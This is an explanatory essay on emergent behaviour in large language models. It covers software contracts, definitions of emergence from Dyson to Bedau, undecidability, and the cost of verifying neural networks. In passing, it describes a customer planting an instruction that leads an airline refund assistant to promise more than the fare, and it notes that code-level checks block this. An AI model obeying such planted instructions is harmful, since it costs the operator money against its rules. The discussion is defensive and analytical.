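# Emergent behaviour in large neural systems and the limits of predicting software from its parts

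## What would it mean to predict a program from its parts?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends more on billions of numbers adjusted by an automatic training process than on rules written by a programmer. Companies build LLMs into chatbots, coding tools and systems that act on a user's behalf, and these products often do things that their makers did not foresee. Engineers and philosophers call such behaviour emergent when analysis of the parts did not predict it, or does not explain it even afterwards. Emergent behaviour is especially awkward for software engineers, who have mostly gained confidence in a program by getting each part right, checking it, and reasoning from the parts to the whole. How far that reasoning applies to LLMs depends on what counts as a part and what anyone can say about a part in advance.

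### Contracts and composition

The reasoning starts from a specification, which describes what a piece of software must do. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, divide this into a statement of the task and a way to check that an output fulfils it. The instruction to solve x³ − x = 0 provides both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation. For most software, the check is a set of tests, each pairing an example input with its correct output.

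Large programs consist of modules, which different people can write and replace separately. A module's contract has a precondition, which must be true when another part of the program calls the module, and a postcondition, which will then be true when the module finishes. Logicians write this as {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P is true before the command C runs, Q is true when C finishes.

The function `sort` takes any finite list of numbers and returns the same numbers in ascending order. The function `contains` takes a list and a number, and returns whether the number is in the list. It checks the middle item, discards the half that cannot hold the number, and repeats, so its precondition is that the list is in ascending order. If a programmer passes the output of `sort` to `contains`, the postcondition of `sort` guarantees that the list is in ascending order and has the same numbers as the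 original. The combination therefore gives the right answer for every list, including lists nobody has tried, and the programmer can swap one sorting method for another without redoing the argument. Without `sort`, the answer can be wrong, because a search for 7 in the list 7, 2, 9 starts at the 2 in the middle, discards everything to its left, and ends by reporting that 7 is absent.

Testing a whole program can reveal bugs but cannot establish that there are none, because any feasible sample leaves nearly every case untried. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the example of a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. He proposed using the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. He also gave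 a rough rule for how reliable the parts must be. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with probability of about p^N. By this rule, a program of 1,000 parts, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct.

How well a program can be predicted from its parts also depends on where engineers draw the boundaries between them. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two designs for a small indexing program. In the design with one module per processing step, a decision to stop holding all the text in memory would have forced changes in every module. In the other, a single module hid the storage method from the rest, so only that module would have had to change. Parnas wrote that one benefit of good modules is that people can study a system one module at a time.

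Testing follows the same structure. Unit tests check one module alone, integration tests check several together, and system tests check the finished product. Stoica and colleagues give the example of a database query engine, in which a parser reads the query, an optimiser plans a fast way to run it, and a third component runs the plan. The optimiser may change a query's speed but must not change its result, and a test can check this. When a result is wrong, an engineer can trace the fault from the engine to a module, then to a function, then to a line.

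This kind of prediction requires parts whose correctness can be defined. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) contrast a program that computes taxes with one that writes captions for photographs. In the tax program, each module's output is right or wrong for a given input. Repairing a module may expose a bug elsewhere, but it should never make the system less correct. The captioner, which Besmira Nushi and colleagues had studied in 2017, chained three learned models: one detected objects, one wrote 500 candidate sentences about them, and one picked the best sentence. For one photograph it produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although there was no computer in the picture. When Nushi's team corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse. It now described a person in glasses holding the bear, though the detector had never reported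 a person. Kästner and colleagues suspect that greater emphasis on the glasses led the sentence-writing model to add a person, as a likelier wearer than a teddy bear, but they admit that the cause is hard to explain.

A single photograph can't show how often repairs backfire, but the reason they can backfire applies more widely. Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody can write down what makes a caption correct. They measure average accuracy over a set of examples instead, and "95% accurate" is a poor basis for the kind of deduction that joined `sort` to `contains`.

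### From a single weight to a team of agents

An LLM-based product mixes learned parts with ordinary ones, and what counts as a part depends on the level of analysis. For example, an airline might run an assistant that answers customers' questions about refunds.

A neuron in the network takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds, and an odd choice in an early round becomes part of the input to all the later ones.

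A weight does have a trivial contract, which is to multiply the incoming number by, say, 0.0213. That description is exact and holds for every input, but it is useless to someone who wants to know whether the assistant will get the refund rules right. The contract of `sort` was useful because the next function needed ascending order. No engineer chose 0.0213 to serve a purpose, and the multiplication's effect on an answer depends on the other weights and on the text, so the weight's contract doesn't specify any of the assistant's behaviour.

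**Training data and reward signals.** In the first stage of training, a program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next, and slightly adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. In later stages, the model produces answers, and a reward signal (a score from people, another model or an automatic check) guides further adjustments towards answers that score well. The parts here are documents and scored answers, and none of them has a post-condition. A document on airline refunds guarantees nothing about the assistant's answers on refunds, because its influence on the weights mixes with that of everything else in the training data. The security researcher Rohlf (2024) concludes in *LLM Emergent Abilities and Weird Machines* that developers discover a model's abilities more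 than they design them.

Serving software loads the weights onto processors, groups requests from many customers for speed, and sends back the tokens. Its parts are conventional functions with conventional contracts, which often don't specify the last digits of a calculation. This small gap affects repeatability.

**The harness** is the ordinary software around the model. It looks up the customer's booking, adds the airline's rules to the prompt and may issue the refund. A model that takes actions in a harness over several steps is an agent. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places in 40 popular open-source agentic systems where the program calls a model and acts on the reply. In ordinary code, Q can follow from the code itself. They point out that after a model call, Q holds only where the surrounding program checks it. A developer can tell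 the model in the prompt never to refund more than the fare, but the model may still do so by mistake or because a customer planted an instruction. Code that compares the refund with the fare fails only if the comparison has a bug. If the model has no access to a refund tool, it can't issue a refund at all.

To find missing checks, the researchers had one LLM agent derive the contract that each call needed, without seeing the code, and another extract the contract that the code enforced. Human reviewers checked each step. Although 82% of the call sites had checks both before and after the call, 63% of the expected constraints went unmet, and only 5.3% of the sites satisfied their whole contract. The last figure is low partly because the expected contracts were demanding, and longer contracts are harder to satisfy in full. The runtime tests are firmer evidence. The researchers triggered 38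 of the 60 mechanisms behind the security-relevant gaps, and a small code change that enforced the missing constraint stopped all 38. So engineers can restore contracts at this level if somebody thinks to write them.

**Other agents.** The assistant might hand a difficult case to a second agent, which then becomes one of the parts. Its contract can hardly specify one exact output. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) defines such a contract by a class of acceptable outcomes, so resolving the case, declining with reasons or passing it to a person may all satisfy the same contract. One agent's post-condition can then satisfy the next agent's precondition, much as with the two functions, except that each agent fulfils its contract only with some probability.

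Multiplying those probabilities, as in Dijkstra's p^N, assumes that the parts fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested this assumption in an experiment of 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which either failed. If two agents each failed independently on a tenth of missions, that share would be only about 5%. Running the second agent on a different model significantly weakened the link between their failures. The 90% figure comes from one fairly small model, Mistral Small 24B, and may not hold for others. Still, an airline that uses a second copy of a model to review the first should not multiply their failure rates.

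### Deterministic, stochastic, non-deterministic, predictable

People who find LLM products surprising often blame randomness. That runs together several properties that can occur separately.

NIST, the US standards institute, calls an algorithm **deterministic** if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. *Determinism*, an article in *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems*, argues that determinism is a property of our models of a system, not of the physical system, and depends on how we define inputs and behaviour. For example, a program that prints the time is deterministic if the clock reading counts as an input, but not if the only input is the press of a button.

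A **stochastic** process involves chance and follows a probability distribution, such as rolling a die. A system is **non-deterministic** from the caller's standpoint when the same request can produce different outputs, whether or not anyone intended randomness. BSI (2024), the British standards body, adds in its lexicon for future flight that the system must be functioning as designed. The definition without this condition is more useful to a caller who cannot see the design.

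**Predictable** describes how well a person with given knowledge can anticipate a given quantity. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines the predictability of AI as the extent to which people can anticipate key indicators such as performance and safety. A system can be predictable in one respect and not in another.

Random behaviour can still be predictable in aggregate. Nobody can predict the next roll of a fair die, but in 6,000 rolls the number of sixes will fall between about 943 and 1,057 95% of the time. Engineers write exact specifications for random systems. Stoica and colleagues cite a standard model of a queue, in which customers arrive at random at an average rate λ and a single server handles them at an average rate μ. The average time a customer spends waiting and being served is 1/(μ − λ). If an average of eight customers arrive per hour and the server can handle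 ten, the average is half an hour, though individual visits vary. Checking such a specification requires statistics rather than a single run.

A system can also be deterministic and still be unpredictable in practice. NIST's *PRNG* entry describes a pseudorandom number generator as a deterministic process that turns a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that appears random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, but in the cryptographic version nobody who lacks the seed can predict the output. Chaotic systems, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, also follow precise rules while their behaviour seems random. Dictionaries sometimes blur the difference between determinism and predictability. Black, in *deterministic algorithm*, defines the term as behaviour that one can completely predict from the input. That is true in principle for anyone who has the whole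 input and can run the algorithm first, but it is little help to an engineer who must approve a refund assistant before customers have written their questions.

### Ordinary software has surprises too

Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, writes that software engineering is unusual because it works with deterministic machines. Structural engineers build in tolerances for what they cannot measure, and Fowler suggests that LLMs may lead software engineers to do the same. This contrast slightly overstates how deterministic conventional software is.

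Programs that do several things at once are non-deterministic. Lampson's *Programming Concurrent Systems* (2023) notes that this makes them hard to reason about and debug. Suppose two processes each add 1 to a counter that stands at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6, and one addition is lost. Programmers call this a race condition, and it may appear once in a million runs. Locks, which make one process wait for the other, let programmers reason as though most of the program ran in a single sequence. Carnegie Mellon University's *Testing in a Non-Deterministic World* (2016) warns that many developers assume a test will always give the same result. Where that assumption is false, the bugs are rare, intermittent and hard to reproduce. Programmers call a test flaky if it both passes and fails on unchanged code.

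Deterministic modules can surprise their developers as well. Kästner and colleagues give the example of call forwarding and call waiting, telephone features that separate teams developed and that competed for the same call when the line was busy. They also describe two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns ":]" into a smiley face. Each works alone, but if the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag. Anyone who considered the two plugins together would have seen the problem, but 20 plugins allow about a million combinations, too many for any developer to consider.

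Conventional software and LLMs therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large. After the counter loses an addition or the weather tag breaks, a programmer can add the missing clause to the contract, such as a requirement to take a lock or to run the smiley plugin last. Most conventional specifications are informal or absent, as Kästner and colleagues concede, but engineers can in principle write one when needed. They could not do so for the captioner, and nobody yet knows what such a clause would look like for the weights of an LLM.

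## What did George Dyson mean by emergent behaviour?

Long before anyone trained an LLM, people worried that knowing a machine's parts might not tell them what it would do. George Dyson's *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), named after an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler, traces that worry from Thomas Hobbes to the World Wide Web. According to *Evolutionary Idea*, a 1997 review in the Los Angeles Times, the book's thesis is that the world's networked computers together form a kind of intelligent life, which may be evolving in ways people will never understand.

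Dyson gives two definitions of emergent behaviour. The first is behaviour that nobody can predict by analysing the system at any level simpler than the whole. The second is "what's left after everything else has been explained". He also warns that explanations of emergence are always a sleight of hand, but says that emergence is real. Dyson writes as though the two definitions were equivalent, but a behaviour can satisfy either one without the other.

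### Von Neumann's triangles and Ashby's gases

Dyson drew on John von Neumann, the mathematician whose 1945 design most computers still follow. In Dyson's account, von Neumann believed that the simplest description of a complex network is the network itself, and that capturing its behaviour in formal logic might be impossible with any amount of computing power.

Von Neumann himself was more tentative. In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), he imagined trying to describe everything that people see as a triangle. Three straight sides are easy to specify, but people also see triangles with curved sides, gaps in the sides, or no drawn sides at all, only a shaded interior. Each case makes the description longer, and its boundaries stay vague. Triangles are also a tiny part of what people recognise as visually alike. He thought there might be no simpler way to state the general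 principle than to describe the connections in the visual part of the brain. Correct photo captions are similarly hard to specify.

Von Neumann qualified his conjecture in two ways. He held that people can always describe any single piece of behaviour completely, if at length, and he still expected a new logical theory of complicated machines. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) left out both qualifications and presented the conjecture as a law, under which the simplest complete model of an organism is the organism itself. Even if that is true, engineers rarely need a complete model. For example, "It answers refund questions in the customer's language" is a short, useful description of an airline's assistant, even though it is very incomplete.

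The other influence was W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Ashby's law of requisite variety, as Dyson paraphrases it, is that an effective control system must be at least as complex as whatever it controls. Dyson and Brockman applied this to software in *CODE*, a published conversation. Dyson argued that nobody could engineer something as complicated as Windows 95 from scratch, so programmers have to build it from components they know work. This is close to the method of modules and contracts, so Dyson was not opposed to building from parts.

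On emergence, though, Ashby held almost the opposite view to Dyson's. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) argued that if an observer has studied each component alone until its response to every input is known, and also knows how the components are connected, the observer can predict the whole and no property emerges. Ashby thought that the usual counterexamples assume very little knowledge of the parts. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but they form a solid when mixed. This would surprise someone who knew only that each is a gas, but not someone who knew how each molecule would respond to every force that could act on it.

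LLMs come close to meeting Ashby's condition, because an engineer with a copy of the network knows how every neuron responds to every input and how the neurons connect. So the network has no emergent behaviour by Ashby's standard, but it seems to have a great deal by Dyson's. Ashby and Dyson can both be right only if they mean different things by prediction.

### Prediction and explanation come apart

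Two examples in the table below, gliders and the R pentomino, come from the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to one fixed rule about its neighbours.

| | Explained from the parts | Not explained from the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable without running the case | The pressure of a gas | The share of random Game of Life grids that soon produce a glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid |
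| Not predictable without running the case | The R pentomino, a five-cell pattern that settles down after 1,103 steps | The photo captioner that added a person in glasses when researchers corrected its input |

Shalizi gives the example of a gas in *Emergent Properties*. No single molecule has a pressure, but physicists can calculate the gas's pressure in advance and explain where it comes from.

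Both Game of Life examples come from *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997). The rule accounts for every birth and death in the R pentomino, but as far as anyone knew, the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow forever was to run it. An observer can also run many random grids, count how many soon produce a glider, and forecast the share in the next batch quite accurately. This doesn't require deriving the share from the rule, which Bedau knew of no way to do without simulation.

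Oddly, behaviour can be emergent by Dyson's unpredictability definition and still be easy to forecast. Anyone can predict the glider share by watching whole grids, but Dyson would have to call it emergent because the prediction involves no analysis of anything simpler. An airline that cannot derive its assistant's error rate from the weights can still measure it on a few thousand conversations. The measured rate should stay roughly right as long as neither the assistant nor the customers' questions change much.

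### The shrinking residue

Ashby relates that chemists spent years looking for whatever makes the rubber molecule contract, but a single molecule doesn't contract when someone stretches it and lets go. In a piece of rubber, the molecules jostle one another, and most of them end up shorter than their full length. Ashby compares this to laying a fifty-foot rope out straight on a crowded beach, where its ends are soon less than fifty feet apart.

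Under Dyson's residue definition, the elasticity of rubber was emergent until chemists explained it, though the rubber had not changed. Emergence therefore depends on who is studying the system as well as on the system itself. The definition is still usable, because predictability is relative in the same way, but anyone who calls a failure emergent should say who could not explain it and what information and tools they had. A developer who can inspect the weights may be able to explain an answer that baffles a customer.

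Dyson's remark about sleight of hand is harder to defend, because the chemists explained rubber without any trick. If emergent behaviour is whatever remains unexplained, then explaining a behaviour removes it from the category, and no explanation could count against Dyson.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its individual parts do not. Under this definition, properties don't stop being emergent once scientists can explain them. Rubber's elasticity remains emergent however well chemists understand it. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for novelty. The drawback for software is that almost everything qualifies. No single weight can answer a question about refunds, so even the assistant's routine correct answers are emergent in McKenzie's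 sense.

### Where analysis ends and simulation begins

Dyson's unpredictability definition has a different weakness because it depends on what counts as "analysis". An engineer can compute every weight's contribution and add up the results to get the network's score for each possible next token. This works at a level far simpler than the whole, so if it counts as analysis, the network's output is never emergent. But the calculation is the same one the network performs when it runs. For the definition to cover anything an LLM does, "analysis" has to mean a method that falls short of running the system.

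Bedau defined this precisely. Let S be a system, D the rule that determines how its parts change from one moment to the next, and P a property of the whole. P is weakly emergent if it follows from D and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying D step by step. The further ahead the engineer wants to predict, the more work the simulation takes. For the refund assistant, D is the network's arithmetic and the procedure for picking tokens, the outside conditions are the prompt and any random numbers, and P might be "the answer promises a refund that the rules forbid".

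Bedau's definition depends on whether a short cut exists, not on whether anyone has found one. Where none exists, even a being that could calculate far faster than any human would have to simulate the system. Bedau can therefore accept Ashby's point that complete knowledge of the parts is enough to determine the behaviour of the whole, while adding that there may be no quick way to work that behaviour out.

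Bedau admits that he has no proof that the R pentomino lacks a short cut. He relies on experience, as engineers do with LLMs. Some properties clearly do have short cuts. An engineer can tell that the assistant cannot issue a refund if it has no refund tool, but may have no such argument about whether it will promise one. The definition applies to one property at a time, so it makes little sense to ask whether an LLM as a whole is weakly emergent.

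Another objection is that simulating a system isn't predicting it. Bedau acknowledges this view and says that weak emergence keeps much of the spirit of older theories that centred on unpredictability. For software, running the system on a prompt is a test, and its result covers only the case tried. Bedau also accepts that the definition covers dull things. Even a knife's ability to slice bread might qualify, because he regards weak emergence as the rule rather than the exception.

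### Reconstruction, deduction and surprise

The physicist Philip Anderson had described a similar asymmetry 25 years before Bedau. In *More Is Different* (1972), which Abbott quotes at length in *Emergence Explained*, Anderson fully accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that scientists could therefore start from those laws "and reconstruct the universe". They need new laws and concepts at each level, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology. Likewise, an engineer can trace an LLM's answer down to arithmetic on weights, but the arithmetic contains no concept of a refund or a false promise. Anderson's argument supports Dyson on the difficulty of predicting a system's behaviour from its parts, but not the idea that explanations must be illusory.

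David Chalmers's *Strong and Weak Emergence* (2006) distinguishes two senses of emergence. A phenomenon is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. It is strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced from the parts even in principle, and Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. Bedau criticises a related idea, that wholes have irreducible powers over their parts, as "uncomfortably like magic" and complains that its defenders keep citing the same old papers. Whether or not consciousness is strongly emergent, the words that an LLM produces are not, since they follow from the arithmetic and the outside conditions.

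Even "weak" emergence has no settled meaning. For Bedau it depends on which derivations exist, and for Chalmers on what people expect. Bar-Yam (2004) applies the term to a relationship between parts and whole that is difficult to understand. IAI's *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, a philosophical critique, argues more broadly that rival accounts of emergence seem to concern entirely different phenomena. Two engineers who both call a failure emergent may therefore mean very different things.

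*Design, Observation, Surprise!* (Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, 1999), which appears in Bedau's anthology *Emergence*, proposes a test for emergence that depends on what an observer expects. A designer describes the local interactions between a system's components in one language. An observer who knows the design then describes the running system's overall behaviour in another language. The behaviour passes the test if the causal link between the two descriptions is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

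For an LLM, the designer's language might describe layers, weights and training, and the observer's might include "it made up a refund policy". The test suits such cases well, but it depends on surprise, which fades. An engineer who has watched a chatbot make up policies ten times expects it to happen again, but may be no closer to explaining why.

### When emergence makes prediction easier

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence helps people predict a system. In their account, a system shows emergence when its parts become organised in a way that allows a new, shorter description, one that omits microscopic detail but still predicts what the system will do. Moving from the detailed description to the short one is called coarse-graining. Molecular dynamics tracks the position and momentum of every particle in a fluid, while fluid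 dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as total mass and pressure. Engineers can build bridges without quantum mechanics for the same reason. Shalizi's definition, which Abbott also quotes, is similar: one set of variables emerges from another if it is a function of the other and can be predicted more efficiently.

Ashby had already shown why this is useful. A beginner studying a cluster of 20,000 stars may ask for the path of every star, which would take many volumes of numbers to record. Usually, though, people need the answer to a simpler question, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread into a disc. Similarly, an airline needs to predict how often its assistant will promise money that the airline does not owe, but not the assistant's exact words.

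Dyson disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues less than it seems, because they mean different things by "simpler". Dyson rules out predicting a system from simpler parts, while Krakauer and colleagues look for a shorter description of the whole, in new variables such as pressure or an error rate. Both could be right about the same system. Von Neumann's conjecture is harder to reconcile with the account Krakauer and colleagues give, because a system that was its own simplest description would have no shorter one. Dyson would consider such a system a perfect example of emergence, but Krakauer and colleagues would not call it emergent.

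Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and expect at least some of them to hold in any case of emergence:

- Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation that has a short description.
- The system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition, and the new state has a new description.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
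- It finds new basic elements for encoding regularities, like the letters of an alphabet.
- Abilities that arise from one task help with others.

Since abruptness is only one of the five, they object to the habit in machine learning of calling any sudden gain in ability emergent.

Software adds a complication, because engineers design it to have short descriptions. A programmer can use `sort` without thinking about the processor's circuits, but nobody calls sorting emergent. Quartz, by contrast, was not designed or trained to be piezoelectric (to produce a voltage under pressure), a property that arises from the way its atoms interact.

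Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, which is typical of physics and chemistry, many nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce something complex. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system becomes complex by taking in structured information from a complicated environment. Brains, economies and LLMs are examples of this second kind. Training adjusts each of an LLM's weights individually.

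If an LLM writes a good answer about refunds, that answer alone doesn't show that the network has organised itself in a new way, because the training data may have contained many similar answers. Krakauer and colleagues therefore want the evidence to include both a short description of the whole and an account of the microscopic mechanism behind it. This is a demanding standard for an engineer, who may be satisfied with a reliable error rate and no mechanism. But without the mechanism, it is hard to know which changes to the product or its users will make that error rate unreliable.

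### Choosing a definition

Nine years before Dyson's book, the computer designer Danny Hillis described the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would simply begin to think. In *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior or, The Songs of Eden* (1988), he found this idea seductive because people could then construct intelligence without first understanding it. But he complained that the concept of emergence gave them no guidance on how to build such a network and no insight into why it would work.

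Dyson's 2019 essay also emphasises that it is possible to build something without understanding it, and LLMs have largely proved him right. But they don't refute Hillis's complaint, because their developers learned what to do from experiments with training methods, data and network size, not from the concept of emergence. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a harsher version of the complaint in 2007. As *Emergence Spirals* summarises it, answering "Why?" with "Emergence!" leaves a phenomenon just as mysterious as before.

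Both complaints are fair when people offer emergence as an explanation. The word can still be useful as a label for what somebody does not know, provided its definition suits that use.

Bedau's definition is the most useful one for planning tests. For each property that matters, an engineer can ask whether it can be settled without running the system. The assistant has no refund tool, so the engineer already knows it can't issue refunds, but has to test how it words its promises. The list of properties that need testing shows where the budget will go.

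An incident report should apply Dyson's two definitions separately and say whether the behaviour was unpredicted, unexplained or both, because the remedies differ. If the team can explain a failure it did not predict, it can add a check for that failure and look for others with the same cause. If it predicted a failure rate but cannot explain it, it can decide whether the rate is tolerable, but it should measure the rate again after every change to the model.

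The surprise test suits a design review. People who know the design can use a prototype and write down whatever they did not expect, which shows where they misunderstand the system. It works best with reviewers who are not yet used to the product's oddities.

Once the product is in use, the practical goal is the kind of coarse-graining Krakauer and colleagues describe. The operator needs a few measurable quantities that forecast trouble, such as the share of conversations in which the assistant mentions a sum of money that isn't in the booking.

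## Can a system be fully known and still be unpredictable?

An engineer with a copy of an LLM's weights knows every part and every connection, which was Ashby's condition for predicting the whole. Four obstacles can still prevent a useful forecast. Running the system may be the quickest way to find out what it does. There may be no method that answers a given question about behaviour for every program. A method may exist but take too long to be practical. Or a tiny error in the assumed starting point may grow until it ruins the forecast. These obstacles affect neural networks to very different degrees.

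### Computational irreducibility

Bedau's weak emergence depends on whether a short cut exists, and short cuts are easiest to study in an elementary cellular automaton. This is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so a rule consists of eight answers. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered the 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110, whose answers spell 110 in binary:

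| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one cell is 1 and all the others are 0. That cell has the neighbourhood 010, so it stays 1. The cell to its left has 001 and becomes 1, while the cell to its right has 100 and stays 0. Repeating the procedure gives:

```
step 0         1
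step 1        11
step 2       111
step 3      1101
step 4     11111
step 5    110001
step 6   1110011
```

Some rules have an obvious shortcut. Under Rule 254, a cell becomes 1 if it or either neighbour is 1, so a single 1 spreads by one cell on each side at every step. After n steps the row contains 2n + 1 ones, so we can calculate that there are 2,000,001 after a million steps without computing the rows in between.

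No formula like this can work for every starting row of Rule 110. In the 1990s Matthew Cook, working for Wolfram, proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation. Some starting rows contain small patterns that travel across a repeating background and change when they collide. Cook arranged these patterns so that their collisions imitate a tag system, a simple machine that removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. Tag systems can imitate any computer program. A formula that gave any later row directly from any starting row would therefore also give the result of any program directly, and some calculations provably have no such shortcut. Some starting rows are still easy to predict, such as a row of 0s, which never changes.

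Wolfram called the lack of a shortcut computational irreducibility, but *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that he did not define it exactly. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) proposed that a process is irreducible, roughly, if any method of finding its state at step n has to pass through much the same states as the simulation does. They proved that no method is then faster than the simulation. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) adds that irreducibility may depend on how someone represents the problem.

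Nobody has proved that an LLM's token-by-token writing is irreducible, and partial shortcuts exist. In many serving systems, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model then checks them all in a single pass. The guesses are often right, but only the large model can confirm them.

### Undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. If D received its own text, it would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

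Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a particular property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has that property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) includes a short version of the proof, which also works for refunds. Suppose the property is "promises more than the fare in reply to at least one question". For any program M and input w, we can write a wrapper that ignores the customer's question, runs M on w and, if M stops, promises a million pounds. If M never stops, the wrapper never replies. A checker that could tell whether the wrapper ever promises more than the fare could therefore tell whether M stops on w, which Turing showed is impossible in general.

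*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) treats an AI model as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and concludes that no general procedure can decide whether a model's outputs would satisfy a given judge. The argument doesn't carry over to a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from the tokens so far to the scores for the next one. A forward pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always stops, so it cannot run an arbitrary program for as long as that program takes. It also has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle an engineer could try them all. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that even for programs in general, Rice's theorem does not rule out settling the question in particular cases.

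Generating a long answer doesn't change this if the model can read only a limited amount of text. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a deterministic model of this kind is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. In *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) reach much the same conclusion about any fixed LLM. Suppose a model reads only the last 1,000 tokens, has a vocabulary of 100,000 and always picks the top-scoring token. There are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, ways to fill those 1,000 positions. If the model generates more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ tokens, it must return to a text it has already read, and from then on it repeats itself.

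Unlimited memory changes the answer. Schuurmans gave Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B an external memory that it could read and write, and showed that the combination could imitate a universal Turing machine. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans later removed the external memory in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026). Their model reads from the front of an unlimited text and adds one or two symbols to the end, much like the tag system inside Rule 110. A universal machine of this type needs 1,857 rules. An automated search found a prompt that made Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct follow every rule correctly, as long as it always chose the top-scoring token.

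Each step of the machine uses one of those rules, so 1,857 checks were enough to establish what the model would do in computations of any length. The same kind of reasoning joined `sort` to `contains`, but we can rarely use it for an LLM because few tasks break down into a short list of exact rules.

Rice's theorem does apply to agents that can loop indefinitely and use tools to read and write unlimited memory. No program can correctly determine, for every set of starting instructions and files, whether such an agent will eventually make a bad promise. Real agents have finite disks and usually a limit on their number of steps. Either limit makes the question decidable, though answering it may take an impractical amount of computation. Engineers can still build systems with known properties, for example by having ordinary code check an assistant's refunds against the fare.

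### The cost of checking

Testing every prompt is impossible. Dijkstra's multiplier already had too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, and the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts far outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Neural-network verifiers avoid this problem by reasoning about whole regions of inputs at once.

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Consider a tiny network that takes a number x between −1 and 1 and outputs ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two maximums gives a limit of 2, which is too high to prove the claim. The engineer can instead split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron outputs 0 and the total is at most 1. If x is negative, the first outputs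 0 and the total is again at most 1. These two cases prove the claim for infinitely many values of x. But each split deals with only one neuron, and 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method finds one or rules one out quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle made up of conditions such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can add up the outputs of one such neuron for each condition, with extra neurons to exclude values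 between 0 and 1. Proving that the total never reaches 0 then amounts to proving that the puzzle has no solution.

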